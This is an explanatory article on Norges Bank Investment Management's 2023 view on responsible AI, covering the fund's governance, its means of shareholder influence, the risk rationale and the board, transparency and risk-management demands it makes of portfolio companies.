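# Norges Bank Investment Management's 2023 expectations of companies on responsible AI

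## The fund, the document and its formal status

"Responsible artificial intelligence" (the AI view, for short) is a statement of about 1,100 words on how Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) wants companies to develop and use AI. NBIM, the arm of Norway's central bank that manages the country's sovereign wealth fund, published it on 15 August 2023. NBIM addressed it to the companies in which the fund holds shares and asked them for accountable boards, openness about how their AI systems work, and risk management that covers harm to people as well as to the business. The statement has no legal force. Any influence it has comes from the fund's size as a shareholder and from how NBIM uses its documents when it meets companies and votes in their board elections.

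### The fund and its manager

The fund is officially the Government Pension Fund Global, but most people call it the oil fund. Norway's parliament passed the founding legislation in 1990, and the first deposit followed in 1996, all of it for investment abroad. The fund still receives oil and gas revenue, but according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The fund in brief*, these deposits account for less than half of its value, and investment returns account for most of the rest. The government may spend only roughly the expected real return, about 3 percent of the fund a year, which pays for almost 20 percent of the state budget.

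The Norwegian people own the fund, and the government and parliament represent them. Parliament set the framework in an act, and the Ministry of Finance has overall responsibility and writes the management mandate. Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the fund under that mandate, and its Executive Board has delegated the daily work to NBIM. The AI view comes from NBIM and carries the names of its managers, so it is best read as an asset manager's opinion and not as Norwegian government policy on AI.

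*Responsible investment 2025*, from Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), states the fund's objective as the highest possible return after costs at an acceptable level of risk, with responsible management as a duty within that aim. The mandate also requires NBIM to follow internationally recognised standards for responsible investment, and it sets one long-term goal for the companies in the portfolio, net zero greenhouse gas emissions. NBIM cites no comparable goal for AI, so it had to argue for its AI view on the ground that badly managed AI could cost the fund money.

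In 2023 the fund was worth about $1.4 trillion. It held shares in 9,200 companies that August, according to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund to firms*, and in 8,859 according to NBIM's report on the year. It owned about 1.5 percent of all listed shares in the world. Technology was the largest sector in its share portfolio, and it was one of the ten biggest investors in Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia. On 30 September 2026 the fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), or more than $2 trillion, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026).

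### How a minority shareholder exerts influence

NBIM is a minority shareholder in every company in its share portfolio, with an average stake of 1.5 percent. "We cannot direct companies to take action," Norges Bank Investment Management (2024) wrote in its responsible investment report for 2023. Its main method is active ownership, which means that it stays on as a shareholder and tries to influence the company through dialogue and voting.

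NBIM first publishes expectation documents on sustainability topics, position papers on corporate governance, and guidelines for its own voting, so that companies know in advance what it wants. It then meets with some of them. In 2023 it held 3,298 meetings with 1,358 companies, about 15 percent of the companies in its portfolio. Some of these meetings were thematic dialogues, in which NBIM takes up one sustainability topic with a selected group of companies over a set period. The 85 percent of companies that had no meeting that year had to learn NBIM's opinions from letters, votes and published texts, which is a good reason to take the wording of the texts seriously.

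Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) voted at 11,468 shareholder meetings in 2023, or 98 percent of the total, and sided with the board on 95 percent of resolutions. This is in line with its *Global voting guidelines*, under which NBIM supports the board by default because the board holds most decision-making authority. But the guidelines allow NBIM to oppose a director or a whole board after material failures in the oversight of social risks, which could presumably include a serious failure with AI.

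NBIM's votes may also influence other shareholders. Since 2021 the fund has announced its votes five days before each meeting. Ruediger Fahlenbrach and Nicolas Rudolf, two academics in Lausanne, studied the effect with Alexis Wegerich, NBIM's head of ESG analytics. They compared meetings where the announcement came in time for other shareholders to act on it with meetings where it came too late. When NBIM announced a vote against a management proposal in time, opposition rose by 3 percentage points on average, about twice the fund's typical holding. The result was preliminary, and Wegerich's job at NBIM is a potential conflict of interest.

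NBIM's last resort is risk-based divestment, which means selling a holding, or declining to buy one, because it judges a company's sustainability risks to be a financial risk. It made 86 such decisions in 2023 and 526 from 2012 through 2023. NBIM says it typically divests from small investments, where talks have failed or are unlikely to work, and always within the limit on how far the fund may deviate from its benchmark index. Under those rules, a threat to sell Microsoft or Nvidia would not be very credible, so in practice NBIM can only talk to the large AI developers and vote its shares.

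Excluding companies on ethical grounds is a separate procedure. The Ministry of Finance writes the ethical guidelines, an independent Council on Ethics recommends exclusions, and Norges Bank's Executive Board decides. NBIM's 2023 list of grounds for exclusion includes certain weapons, tobacco, coal, gross corruption and human rights violations. AI is not on the list, although a company that used AI to violate human rights could in principle fall under the existing criteria. In February 2026 NBIM said this ethical framework was under revision.

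### From an interview to a publication

Nicolai Tangen, NBIM's chief executive, announced the AI view in an interview that the Financial Times published on 28 April 2023. He urged governments to regulate AI faster and promised to issue guidelines that August on how portfolio companies should use the technology ethically. He also said the fund might itself use AI to help it vote on "tens of thousands of motions" at the following year's shareholder meetings. Aaj News' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund chief seeks state regulation of AI* (2023) relayed the interview the same day.

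Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) kept to the timetable and lists the AI view under 15 August 2023. The byline names Tangen, chief governance and compliance officer Carine Smith Ihenacho, and the corporate governance team. Employees from across the organisation also contributed. The April promise concerned "ethical" use, while the title has "responsible". The change may mean little, but "responsible" fits the document better. At the fund, ethics is the ground for exclusions under the ministry's guidelines, while responsible investment is work that NBIM does on its own account in pursuit of return.

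Tangen and Smith Ihenacho then presented the text at the Arendal Week, a yearly festival of political debate on Norway's south coast. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Panel discussion* (2023), a notice of 22 August, lists the other panellists as Finn Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council, Sven Størmer Thaulow of the media group Schibsted, and Inga Strümke, an AI researcher at the university NTNU. Liv Dingsør, who heads Digital Norway, led the conversation.

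### What kind of document it is

Outside sources used different terms for the document NBIM published. The Star's *Norway sovereign wealth fund warns of AI risks* (2023) called it a paper, and The Next Web (2023) called it a letter. Morrison's (2023) summary for corporate secretaries, *Norges Bank Articulates Responsible AI Expectations*, called it a set of expectations. A year later, a Reuters story published in the Cyprus Mail as *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024) called it guidance.

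Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) calls the document a "view". It started a series of views in 2023 and published two that year, the one on AI and, a month later, one on companies' use of voluntary carbon credits. NBIM's *Our views* defines them as "point-in-time opinions on topical issues" that matter to NBIM as an investor. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho write in the AI view that their position is "likely to evolve".

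Expectation documents are an older and firmer category. NBIM has published them since 2008, and in 2023 they covered ten topics, including climate change, human rights, children's rights, tax and corruption. NBIM directs them mainly at company boards and describes them as the basis of its dialogue with companies. *Human rights*, one of the ten, uses the standard wording, describing itself as a "starting point for our interaction with companies" on its subject. AI had no expectation document of its own, so Morrison's label was formally wrong, but the mistake is understandable. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho never write "we expect" when they set out the elements of responsible AI, but they do write that companies "should" do many things and "must" be proactive about AI risks. A company secretary who reads "must" in a text from a large shareholder probably won't check whether it is formally an expectation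 document.

NBIM added to the confusion by publishing a new expectation document on consumer interests in the same week. Reuters announced it for the Wednesday, the day after the AI view. According to NBIM's report for 2023, the document covers product safety and integrity, responsible commercial practices, and "data governance, privacy and AI". NBIM expects companies to build consumer issues into their strategy and risk management, be open about material consumer concerns, and engage responsibly with the people affected. Reuters reported a "heavy focus on AI" and said that NBIM would concentrate its talks on health care, finance and the large technology companies, where the effect on consumers would be strongest.

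Reuters also attributed to the consumer document demands that appear almost word for word in the AI view, such as that companies be able to explain how they have designed, trained and tested their systems. The story does not mention the AI view. NBIM published both documents, and only the consumer document is a formal expectation document. Readers who relied on Reuters would have concluded that NBIM had published a single document on AI and that it was a formal expectation document.

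The distinction between an expectation document and a view matters in practice because NBIM has built several routines on its expectation documents. It bases its thematic dialogues on them. Every year it assesses what companies disclose on these topics and contacts those with the weakest disclosure. It contacted 88 companies in 2023, and it added the consumer document to the assessment in the year the document was published. Its model for identifying companies with high environmental, social and governance risk covers all the topics in the expectation documents. NBIM also measures companies against its public expectations before it votes on other shareholders' environmental or social proposals. Views are not automatically included in these yearly routines, so someone at NBIM has to decide to act on them.

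If a bank lets an AI system decide on loans, a refused customer is a consumer, so NBIM can raise the matter under the consumer document. Smith Ihenacho gave this example to Reuters, saying people should be able to go back to the company and ask why they did not get the loan. An employer that sifts job applications with AI would fit more naturally under the expectation documents on human capital management or human rights. A developer whose model makes it easy for others to spread false information on a large scale is harder to place, because the people harmed may be neither its customers nor its staff. The human rights document might cover this, but NBIM names the problem in its AI view, so it relies most on the less formal text for the AI risks that spread furthest through society.

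The difference between a view and an expectation document is easy to overstate. Neither binds a company, and NBIM calls even its voting guidelines non-binding. NBIM also acted on AI without waiting for an expectation document. In 2023 it sent its AI view to the boards of 60 of its largest holdings, and Tangen told the Financial Times, as The Next Web reported, that the fund would vote against companies without enough AI expertise on the board. The label does indicate how long a text is likely to last. NBIM keeps expectation documents in place and revises them from time to time, as it did with those on climate, biodiversity and tax in 2023, whereas a view carries a date and may become obsolete.

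Why NBIM chose the lighter form is less clear. It may have done so because AI was moving too fast and standards were still unsettled, though unsettled standards had not stopped it from issuing an expectation document on biodiversity in 2021, when it noted that principles and standards in that field were still evolving. The two cases may differ only because the views series did not exist in 2021.

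A view can also lead to an expectation. When NBIM later published a view in favour of employee share ownership, IPE, a trade publication for pension investors, reported that the subject would become part of what the fund expects of companies. In mid-2026, however, NBIM's *Expectation documents* listed no document on AI. The list still included consumer interests, but it had shrunk to eight titles, apparently because a single document on nature had replaced those on water, biodiversity and oceans.

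## Why the fund treats AI as a risk, and which companies it addresses

In the AI view, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho write that AI can lead to "significant gains for companies" but also exposes them to regulatory, operational and reputational risks. A bank whose lending model discriminates, for example, might have to pay a fine, switch the model off and explain itself to its customers. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho also list risks to people outside the company. These include harm to privacy, security, personal freedom and non-discrimination, all of which they treat as human rights, and large-scale misinformation, deception and manipulation.

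NBIM calls the risks of AI "severe and uncharted" and says the pace of AI development makes them hard to predict and manage. But the document doesn't rank the risks, so a company can't tell from it whether NBIM worries more about biased hiring tools or election propaganda. It also doesn't estimate how likely any of the risks is or describe a case in which one came true.

Tangen and Smith Ihenacho do not mention human extinction, AI systems acting outside human control, or job losses in their account of the risks. The Next Web's *Norwegian wealth fund warns of AI risks* (2023) remarked that the fund had not gone so far as to mention "the doom of humankind". Some of the wording is still much like that used by people who fear losing control of advanced AI. Companies should be able to explain how their systems "align with human values and intent", ensure "effective human oversight and control",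 and add further controls where a system could pose particularly severe risks. However, a company could meet all of these demands while considering only risks such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice.

Tangen and Smith Ihenacho are similarly cautious in discussing an international oversight body. They write that "many experts and companies" have pointed to such a body as a suitable solution, but they do not say that NBIM wants one.

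The omission of jobs is harder to explain, because people can worry about unemployment without believing in superhuman machines. Tangen told Reuters that AI was "potentially a massive driver for productivity and efficiency", and companies may get part of that efficiency by employing fewer people. In *Tangen: Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, a statement to parliament's finance committee, Tangen (2026) reported a productivity gain of over 20 percent at NBIM, based on a survey of its own staff, and said it had not come from replacing people with machines. That may well be true of an investment manager with 680 employees, but it is weak evidence about jobs in call centres.

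### The diversified investor's argument

Tangen and Smith Ihenacho need only a few sentences to explain why all this should matter to an investor. The following is a reconstruction, with the unstated steps filled in:

1. The fund owns a small part of most large listed companies in the world and will hold them for a long time.
2. Harm that one company causes with AI can reduce the value of other companies in the portfolio.
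3. Clear rules, certainty about liability and common safety standards reduce such harm.
4. Rules do not cover everything, so much still depends on how companies behave.
5. The fund therefore gains from good regulation and from responsible conduct, even where a single company might earn more without them.

Tangen and Smith Ihenacho call the fund "long-term" and "diversified", but the argument depends on a step they never state, which is that one company's mistakes can harm other companies. An investor who owns nearly everything loses money on its other shares from some of those mistakes. Someone who owned only one AI company could reject the conclusion, because much of the losses from that company's mistakes would fall on other people.

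The fund is diversified by number of companies but much less so by value. According to Reuters, technology shares made up 11.9 percent of the fund's total value at the end of 2022. Tangen told parliament that three years later the ten largest companies accounted for 21.3 percent of its share portfolio, and that seven of the ten were US technology firms. About 70 percent of the fund was in shares, so those ten companies made up roughly 15 percent of the whole fund. Tangen called it a concentration "the like of which we have never seen in the fund's history".

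These companies also share many of the same risks. In *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), a letter to the Ministry of Finance that Tangen co-signed, Norges Bank wrote that many of the largest companies depend on the return on investment in AI infrastructure, US technology regulation, and access to advanced semiconductors. The bank had also run stress tests to estimate what the fund would lose in a very bad but conceivable case. In the 2024 test, AI companies earned less than investors expected, and the fund would lose 18 percent. In the 2025 test, run when the index was even more concentrated, AI failed to deliver the expected productivity gains, and the fund would lose 35 percent, or more than 7,000 billion kroner based on its value at the end of 2025. Digi.no's *Tangen: Oljefondet sårbart for KI-boble* (2026) quotes Tangen as saying in August 2026 that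 different things used to go wrong at different companies, but now a single thing could sink much of the portfolio.

Tangen and Smith Ihenacho's 2023 account of AI risk dealt with AI that harms people or fails in use. It did not discuss the danger examined in the stress tests, which is that AI earns too little. A company could follow every recommendation in the AI view and still be badly overvalued.

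Concentration also affects the argument for regulation, because it gives NBIM more reason to fear a serious AI accident at a large developer but also more to lose from rules that slow those developers down. NBIM cannot easily avoid the problem by selling because, according to Norges Bank, the fund's size leaves very limited scope for rapid divestment in a crisis. The bank also advised against capping the fund's exposure to single companies or sectors, partly because investors now price companies well outside the technology sector on the expected benefits of AI, so a sector cap would cover only part of the exposure. The difficulty of selling gives NBIM a good reason to care how the companies behave, and that reason has become stronger since 2023.

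How far harm spreads from one company to another depends on the kind of harm. If an insurer's model wrongly rejects claims from disabled customers, those customers suffer and the insurer may be fined, but its competitors might even gain. A diversified shareholder seems to lose nothing beyond the fine. Other cases fit the argument better. AI tools that help criminals can raise security costs for every company, and Tangen told parliament that people who wish the fund ill were already using the technology against it. Many businesses also rely on the same few suppliers. Norges Bank describes the services of the US technology companies as very important to many organisations, including itself, so a failure at one of them could stop work at thousands of others.

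The financial argument therefore supports action on fraud, security and widespread failures better than action on discrimination or privacy. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho have a different basis for addressing those last two harms. They call responsible AI "a core element of responsible business conduct" and refer companies to two general standards, the OECD's guidelines for multinationals and the United Nations' principles on how businesses should treat human rights. Under these standards, a company should respect human rights whether or not a violation would cost its shareholders money. NBIM's mandate requires it to follow such standards, so the AI view does not depend entirely on the financial argument, although that argument makes up most of its opening case.

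### Regulation as a remedy and as a risk

Tangen and Smith Ihenacho want regulation that is "comprehensive and cohesive". They expect it to make markets more predictable, settle who is liable when AI causes damage, and set clear safety standards. On liability, suppose for example that a hospital company buys a diagnostic system from a software company and the system misses a cancer. If the law is unclear about which of them pays, both may avoid using a helpful product, or both may use it carelessly, assuming the other will pay. The fund probably owns shares in both, so it gains little from a rule that favours one of them and more from a rule that gets them to prevent the mistake.

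However, they also put regulatory risk first among the risks to companies, and Norges Bank's 2026 letter treats US technology regulation as a risk to a large part of the index. These positions are consistent if the fund worries about sudden or conflicting rules and wants stable ones. But stable rules can also be expensive. A predictable requirement to test every new model for six months would still cost Microsoft and Alphabet money. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho do not say how much profit NBIM would give up for safety, or whether it thinks it would have to give up any.

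Tangen did not expect global rules soon. According to The Next Web, he thought they would be "very hard" to achieve because AI was used everywhere, from education and the military to cars and finance. Smith Ihenacho told Reuters that there were "no proper regulations in place yet". In July 2023, US AI companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House, including watermarking AI-generated content. She called these commitments "a good start" but said more was needed, and that investors like NBIM could "come in and fill the gap".

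That is a large claim for a minority shareholder, which cannot fine a company or take a product off the market as a regulator can. But NBIM, unlike a national regulator, can make the same request to competitors in many countries. This helps because a company that slows down alone to test its products may lose business to a less careful rival. The AI view also encourages companies to deal "constructively and transparently" with regulators and standard setters. An investor could check whether a company is transparent by asking it to publish its lobbying positions. Checking whether it is constructive is much harder, since companies usually describe their lobbying that way even when they oppose a safety law.

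### The fund's own profits from AI

An obvious objection to treating AI as a risk is that the fund makes a lot of money from its rapid spread. The Next Web reported the fund's view of AI alongside its gain of 1,501 billion kroner in the first half of 2023, and attributed much of that gain to the AI boom. The figure covers the whole fund, so it overstates what AI contributed. But the fund does profit from AI. Tangen told parliament in 2026 that the fund was among those who stand to benefit from the technology, and that it had earned 1,614 billion kroner from the seven largest US technology companies in five years.

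Tangen said in 2023 that companies must use AI and use it responsibly. He told Reuters that he expected them to use it "for the best possible benefit of the business", and that companies that refused to engage with it would "disqualify themselves as being complete morons". In the same interview he said that "we need to make sure that it is used in the right way".

This is a reasonable answer to a charge of hypocrisy, since people can profit from owning a factory and still want to prevent a fire. It is less useful to a board deciding whether to release a product now or test it for another three months. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho write that boards should balance competitive deployment against potential risks, including risks to people and wider society, but they don't say which should give way when the two conflict. If anything, a nervous board would be more inclined to release the product after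 hearing Tangen's blunt words about companies that hold back.

### Which companies the fund addresses

The AI view applies to every portfolio company that develops or uses AI, which by now must be nearly all of them. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho place "a particular responsibility" on companies that develop or own AI systems, and they ask for governance and due diligence (continuing work to find, prevent and remedy harm linked to a company's business) in proportion to the potential impact. Smith Ihenacho told Reuters that the large technology companies were singled out because they are driving the change and so "have to take responsibility for their development and use of AI".

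The AI view contains more than one measure of proportionality. Due diligence should match the "potential impacts" of the AI, while board expertise should match the company's "risk exposure and business model". These measures can rank companies differently. A small software company that sells a tool for ranking emergency patients may have a simple business and a board of five, yet its tool could affect thousands of lives. A supermarket chain may spend far more on AI, but if it only forecasts how much milk to order, the worst result is probably wasted milk. The small company needs much stricter checks if the measure is impact, though the supermarket might come first if the measure is the money at stake for shareholders. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho include risks to people when they discuss risk management, so they probably mean impact, but they set no thresholds and leave each company to judge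 where it falls.

The expectations name no industries. The focus on health care, finance and large technology companies came with the consumer document, though it fits the fund's investments well, given its large holdings in Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia. Smith Ihenacho said NBIM had already discussed AI with the large US technology companies before August 2023.

### Developers that were not on the stock market

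NBIM could not approach every leading developer as a shareholder. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies in 2023, and the fund's mandate rules out investing in nearly all private companies. Norges Bank's *Government Pension Fund Global* (2019) quotes an exception, in force since 2011, for unlisted companies "where the board has expressed an intention to seek a listing". Anthropic went public three years after NBIM published the AI view, and Norges Bank still counted OpenAI as a future listing in September 2026. Other state investors work under different rules. GIC, which manages part of Singapore's reserves, was among Anthropic's largest investors before the company went public, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026).

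NBIM had no vote on OpenAI's board and could not claim a meeting as a shareholder, but it had an indirect route to the company through Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI and built OpenAI's models into its own products. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho ask companies to prevent and mitigate risks "across the AI value chain" where they cause or contribute to harm, so NBIM could ask Microsoft how it had checked those models.

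Listings began to close this gap in 2026. Gullestad (2026), in *Varsler at KI-bobla vil sprekke*, reported that Audun Myhra Bergwitz, an adviser at the campaign group Attac, wanted the fund to think carefully before buying into SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as they went public. Bergwitz feared that an AI bubble would burst and wipe out much of the fund's value. Tangen was asked a similar question about SpaceX in an interview relayed by Teknisk Ukeblad's *Nicolai Tangen: Oljefondet kommer nok til å kjøpe aksjer i SpaceX*. He said the fund follows global indices fairly closely, so it has to buy a little of a giant company when it lists, and it might gain or lose on the investment. By this reasoning, a developer's safety record has little effect on whether the fund buys its shares.

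The fund did buy shares in SpaceX. The Straits Times' *Norway’s wealth fund holds US$1.2 billion stake in SpaceX* (2026) put its stake at 0.05 percent on 30 June, far below the fund's usual 1.5 percent, probably because SpaceX sold only a small share of the company. The $1.22 billion holding equals about 1.6 percent of the $75 billion that SpaceX planned to raise, but this comparison is rough because the share price had since moved. Elon Musk controls more than 80 percent of the votes, so NBIM could not outvote him even if every other shareholder joined it.

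Anthropic followed on 19 November 2026, when its shares opened 34 percent above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). CNA valued the company at just under $1.8 trillion at the end of that day. The fund has disclosed no holding, but its latest published list is from 30 June, almost five months before Anthropic went public. Tangen's reasoning about SpaceX suggests that the fund has bought Anthropic shares or soon will. If it took the same 0.05 percent, the stake would be worth about $900 million. The list of holdings at the end of 2026 should show whether it had bought any by then.

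## What the document asks of companies

In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho group their demands under three headings: board accountability, transparency and explainability, and robust risk management. They use "must" only twice, to say that companies must be proactive about AI risks and open about their objectives, and that their governance and due diligence must be proportionate to potential impacts. Most of the other demands use "should", but some follow "we believe" or appear as plain statements about what responsible companies do.

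| Heading | "Must" or "should" | "We believe" or a plain statement |
|---|---|---|
| Board accountability | Oversee the company's AI policies | Answer for the company's AI; balance competition against risk; oversee company culture; have enough expertise |
| Transparency and explainability | Explain how the company designed, trained and tested its systems; give auditors and regulators information; make it clear when people are dealing with AI | Tell people how AI is used in outcomes that affect them; give them access to remedy |
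| Risk management | Be proactive; evaluate limitations and the consequences of failure; add controls for severe risks; ensure human oversight | Have systems independently verified and regularly audited; take particular care with children and other vulnerable people |

Some of the most expensive demands are worded more softly. An independent audit costs money and may reveal something embarrassing, and access to remedy could mean paying compensation. A company that wanted to do as little as possible could argue that NBIM had only expressed an opinion about audits. But the wording doesn't reliably show what NBIM cares about. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho write only that the board's work "will require" proportionate expertise, yet this is the issue over which Tangen threatened to vote against companies.

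Morrison kept the three headings in her summary for corporate secretaries but left out access to remedy, regular audits, human oversight and the extra controls for severe risks. A secretary who read only the summary would have thought NBIM was asking for much less than it was.

### Board accountability

The board is accountable for AI that the company uses as well as AI that it develops. If a hotel chain buys a booking assistant that starts steering disabled guests towards more expensive rooms, the chain's directors cannot simply refer complaints to the supplier.

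The board's job is to oversee the company's AI policies, which managers would normally write. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho want governance that suits the company's business and uses of AI, draws on tools from its sector, and changes as the risks change. A mining company that copied a bank's policy, for example, would have detailed rules on credit scoring but none on driverless trucks.

Norges Bank Investment Management also expects boards to have AI expertise in proportion to the company's exposure, which does not have to mean appointing an AI specialist. Smith Ihenacho explained a year later, in a story carried by the Cyprus Mail, that the directors as a group should understand the company's use of AI.

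Company culture is the hardest part for an outsider to check. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) suggests some visible signs of a good culture, such as including responsible AI in employees' evaluations or letting staff report problems through a whistleblower procedure.

### Transparency and explainability

The OECD distinguishes transparency from explainability. Transparency means telling people that AI is in use and helping them understand how a company develops, trains and operates it. Explainability means helping people understand how the system reached a particular outcome.

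By these definitions, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho mostly ask for transparency under this heading. A company can describe how it designed, trained and tested a system without explaining any single decision. They come closest to asking for explainability when they call it a core part of responsible business to inform people "of how AI is used in outcomes that affect them". A company could do even that by telling job applicants only that a computer ranked them.

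The expectation covers systems that companies "develop or use", so a company that buys AI needs information from the supplier. For example, a retailer that signs a contract without asking how the supplier tested the product will have little to tell its customers.

Tangen and Smith Ihenacho want stakeholders in general to be able to assess a system's potential impacts and understand its accuracy, efficiency and reliability. Auditors, regulators and other "relevant and trusted third parties" should get enough information to verify the system and assess its risks. This lets a company keep trade secrets from its competitors, but it also lets the company decide whom to trust, and it might exclude a critical academic. The OECD also protects secrets, and does not think transparency has to extend to source code or datasets unless the law requires it, since these may be too technical to help anyone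 understand an outcome.

Tangen and Smith Ihenacho also consider transparency key to informed consent. This makes more sense for a shopper who can choose between a chatbot and a telephone line than for a job applicant, who can refuse the AI only by not applying.

The vaguest expectation is that companies explain how their systems "align with human values and intent". A developer could publish the rules it trained a model to follow and report how often the model broke them in tests. But people disagree about values, and the document does not specify whose values count or what evidence would be enough.

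### Risk management

Norges Bank Investment Management expects companies to identify, assess and mitigate risks to business, people and society. It asks them to evaluate both a system's limitations and the potential consequences of its failure, and a company needs to consider the two together. For example, speech recognition that struggles with strong accents is a nuisance in a music app, but in an emergency call centre it could send an ambulance to the wrong address.

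Tangen and Smith Ihenacho ask for additional controls on systems that could pose particularly severe risks, but they don't name any controls or define "severe". The OECD lists several possibilities, including releasing a system gradually, limiting how many outputs each user can generate, and planning in advance how to suspend it. It also wants a model that has proved capable of causing harm to meet a high standard before it is put back into use.

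The document says human oversight should be "effective", which rules out some common arrangements. For example, an employee who has ten seconds to approve each of a computer's recommendations will probably approve nearly all of them.

Finally, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho believe outsiders should verify and regularly audit AI systems, guidelines and risk management processes. Auditors can check guidelines mostly by reading documents and interviewing staff, but they have to test a system. The document does not specify how often audits should happen or whether a firm that the company pays counts as independent. Frequency matters because, if a developer updates its model every month, a yearly audit will mostly cover versions that nobody uses any more.

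### The human rights standards behind the demands

Tangen and Smith Ihenacho refer companies to four international standards. They want companies to build on two that apply to business in general. They write that policies in line with the other two, which deal with AI, can ensure "minimum safeguards".

- The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights go beyond obeying the law. They ask each company for a public policy, due diligence, and a way to remedy harm it has caused or contributed to.
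- The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises cover more subjects, including consumer interests, and since 2023 the OECD has used them to ask for due diligence on harm related to technology. According to OECD Watch's *OECD Guidelines*, they do not bind companies, but governments that sign them must see that they are implemented, and there are state-run procedures for handling complaints.
- The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains the OECD AI Principles. These add that people whom an AI system harms should be able to challenge its output, and that companies should keep track of the data and decisions behind a system.
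- UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) adds ethical impact assessments. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises two of its other points as keeping humans liable for what AI systems do and, as a rule, not leaving life-and-death decisions to AI.

The UN and OECD standards also explain the phrase "cause or contribute to", which Tangen and Smith Ihenacho use to say when a company is responsible for harm in the AI value chain. This chain runs from the suppliers of data and chips through the developer to the companies that use the finished system. John Ruggie, who drafted the Guiding Principles, wrote in a letter that companies can cause harm, contribute to it, or be linked to it without contributing, and that each situation carries a different responsibility (Ruggie, 2016).

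The OECD gives an invented example of each way a company can be involved in harm. A company causes harm if it trains a model on its users' private data without properly telling them and the model then leaks the data to other people. A company contributes to harm if it sells software for monitoring workers, without adequate safeguards, to an employer with a record of illegal union busting, and the employer uses it to find and dismiss organisers. A company is directly linked to harm, without contributing to it, if it develops a system to detect skin cancer using medical images bought from a supplier whose workers suffer psychologically from labelling graphic pictures all day without support. The OECD expects the developer to press the supplier to improve. If it keeps buying and does nothing, it may over time become a contributor.

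Tangen and Smith Ihenacho mention causing harm and contributing to it, but not being directly linked to it. Read literally, their text would give the cancer company no responsibility for the people labelling its images. The omission is probably shorthand, because Norges Bank Investment Management uses the same two verbs when it describes its own search for harmful companies. A company that builds on the UN Guiding Principles, as Tangen and Smith Ihenacho ask, will also find direct links covered there.

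Tangen and Smith Ihenacho also ask for particular care with people in "vulnerable and marginalised situations", and children are the only group they name. The United Nations similarly wants companies to pay special attention to such groups when assessing harm and when checking whether remedies work for them. Average results can hide failures that affect them. A system that works for 98 percent of its users may still fail most wheelchair users if wheelchair users are only 2 percent of the total. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho recommend using diverse teams and datasets and consulting stakeholders to catch such problems.

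### The refused loan

In the loan example that Smith Ihenacho gave Reuters, the customer asks "how does your algorithm work?" and "Why did I not get the loan?" The customer might be a nurse whose bank refused her a 300,000-kroner loan within seconds.

The bank should have made it clear that an AI system was involved. The bank can answer her first question with a general account. The system learned from ten years of loans which borrowers tended to repay, and the bank tested it on loans kept out of the training data.

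The answer to her second question has to be about her own case. The OECD suggests giving the main factors in the decision or explaining why a similar-looking case ended differently. The bank might tell the nurse that her income was high enough but that she had changed jobs four months earlier, which the system weighs heavily. She could reply that she had only moved from one public hospital to another and had never missed a month's pay. The explanation would do her little good without access to remedy, which in this case means an employee with the authority to reconsider and overturn the refusal.

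The bank's risk management should have started long before she applied. The OECD notes that some existing frameworks class credit scoring as potentially high-risk, so the system is a good candidate for additional controls. The bank should check how well it works for people with short credit histories, such as recent immigrants. Removing ethnicity from the data is not enough to prevent discrimination, because a postcode can reveal much the same information. An independent auditor could test for this by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in postcode.

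The directors need to know that the bank lets AI refuse loans, and they should see figures on complaints, but they do not need to hear about the nurse. If employees overturn 40 of every 100 refusals that customers contest, the board has reason to doubt the system, even if it is profitable.

A bank can do all of this with existing methods, especially if its scoring model is fairly simple. But the AI view gives the nurse no rights. If the bank ignores her, she has to rely on the law, and NBIM can raise the matter only if it finds out.

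### A model that nobody can fully explain

A developer of a large general-purpose model has a harder task. Suppose a pharmacist asks the model for the right dose of a medicine for a child and gets a wrong answer. The developer can describe the training data and the tests, including how often the model made mistakes on medical questions. But the developer cannot fully explain why the model gave this answer, which came from calculations with billions of numbers that training adjusted automatically.

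The OECD acknowledges such a limit. It writes that requiring explainability may reduce the accuracy of some types of AI systems, because the developer may have to cut the number of variables until humans can follow them. The OECD does not name large language models here, but the reasoning applies especially to them, because a model small enough for a person to follow could not do most of what customers pay for. The OECD's AI Principles, as revised in May 2024, make a similar allowance by asking for information on the factors behind an output "where feasible and useful".

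The developer can still meet most of the demands in the AI view without explaining the model's individual answers. Its board can oversee AI policies and acquire the necessary expertise. The company can explain how it designed, trained and tested the model, tell users that they are talking to a machine, and open its tests to auditors and regulators. It can also study the model's weaknesses and add controls for dangerous subjects.

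The developer can meet other demands only in part. It can show that the model behaved well in its tests, but not that the model will "align with human values and intent" in situations the tests did not cover. The developer also cannot give a single useful accuracy figure, since a model may be excellent at translation and poor at paediatric doses. Human oversight has to mean monitoring the system and being able to shut it down, because nobody can read millions of answers a day. Remedy is also difficult because the pharmacist may be using another company's product built on the model, in which case the developer might never learn that a child received the wrong dose. The OECD points out that a company with a general-purpose system may be linked to harm through hundreds or thousands of business relationships.

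The missing explanation also weakens risk management. The OECD describes explainability as crucial for learning from failures. A developer that does not know why the model got the dose wrong can correct that answer and test many similar questions, but it cannot be sure it has removed the cause.

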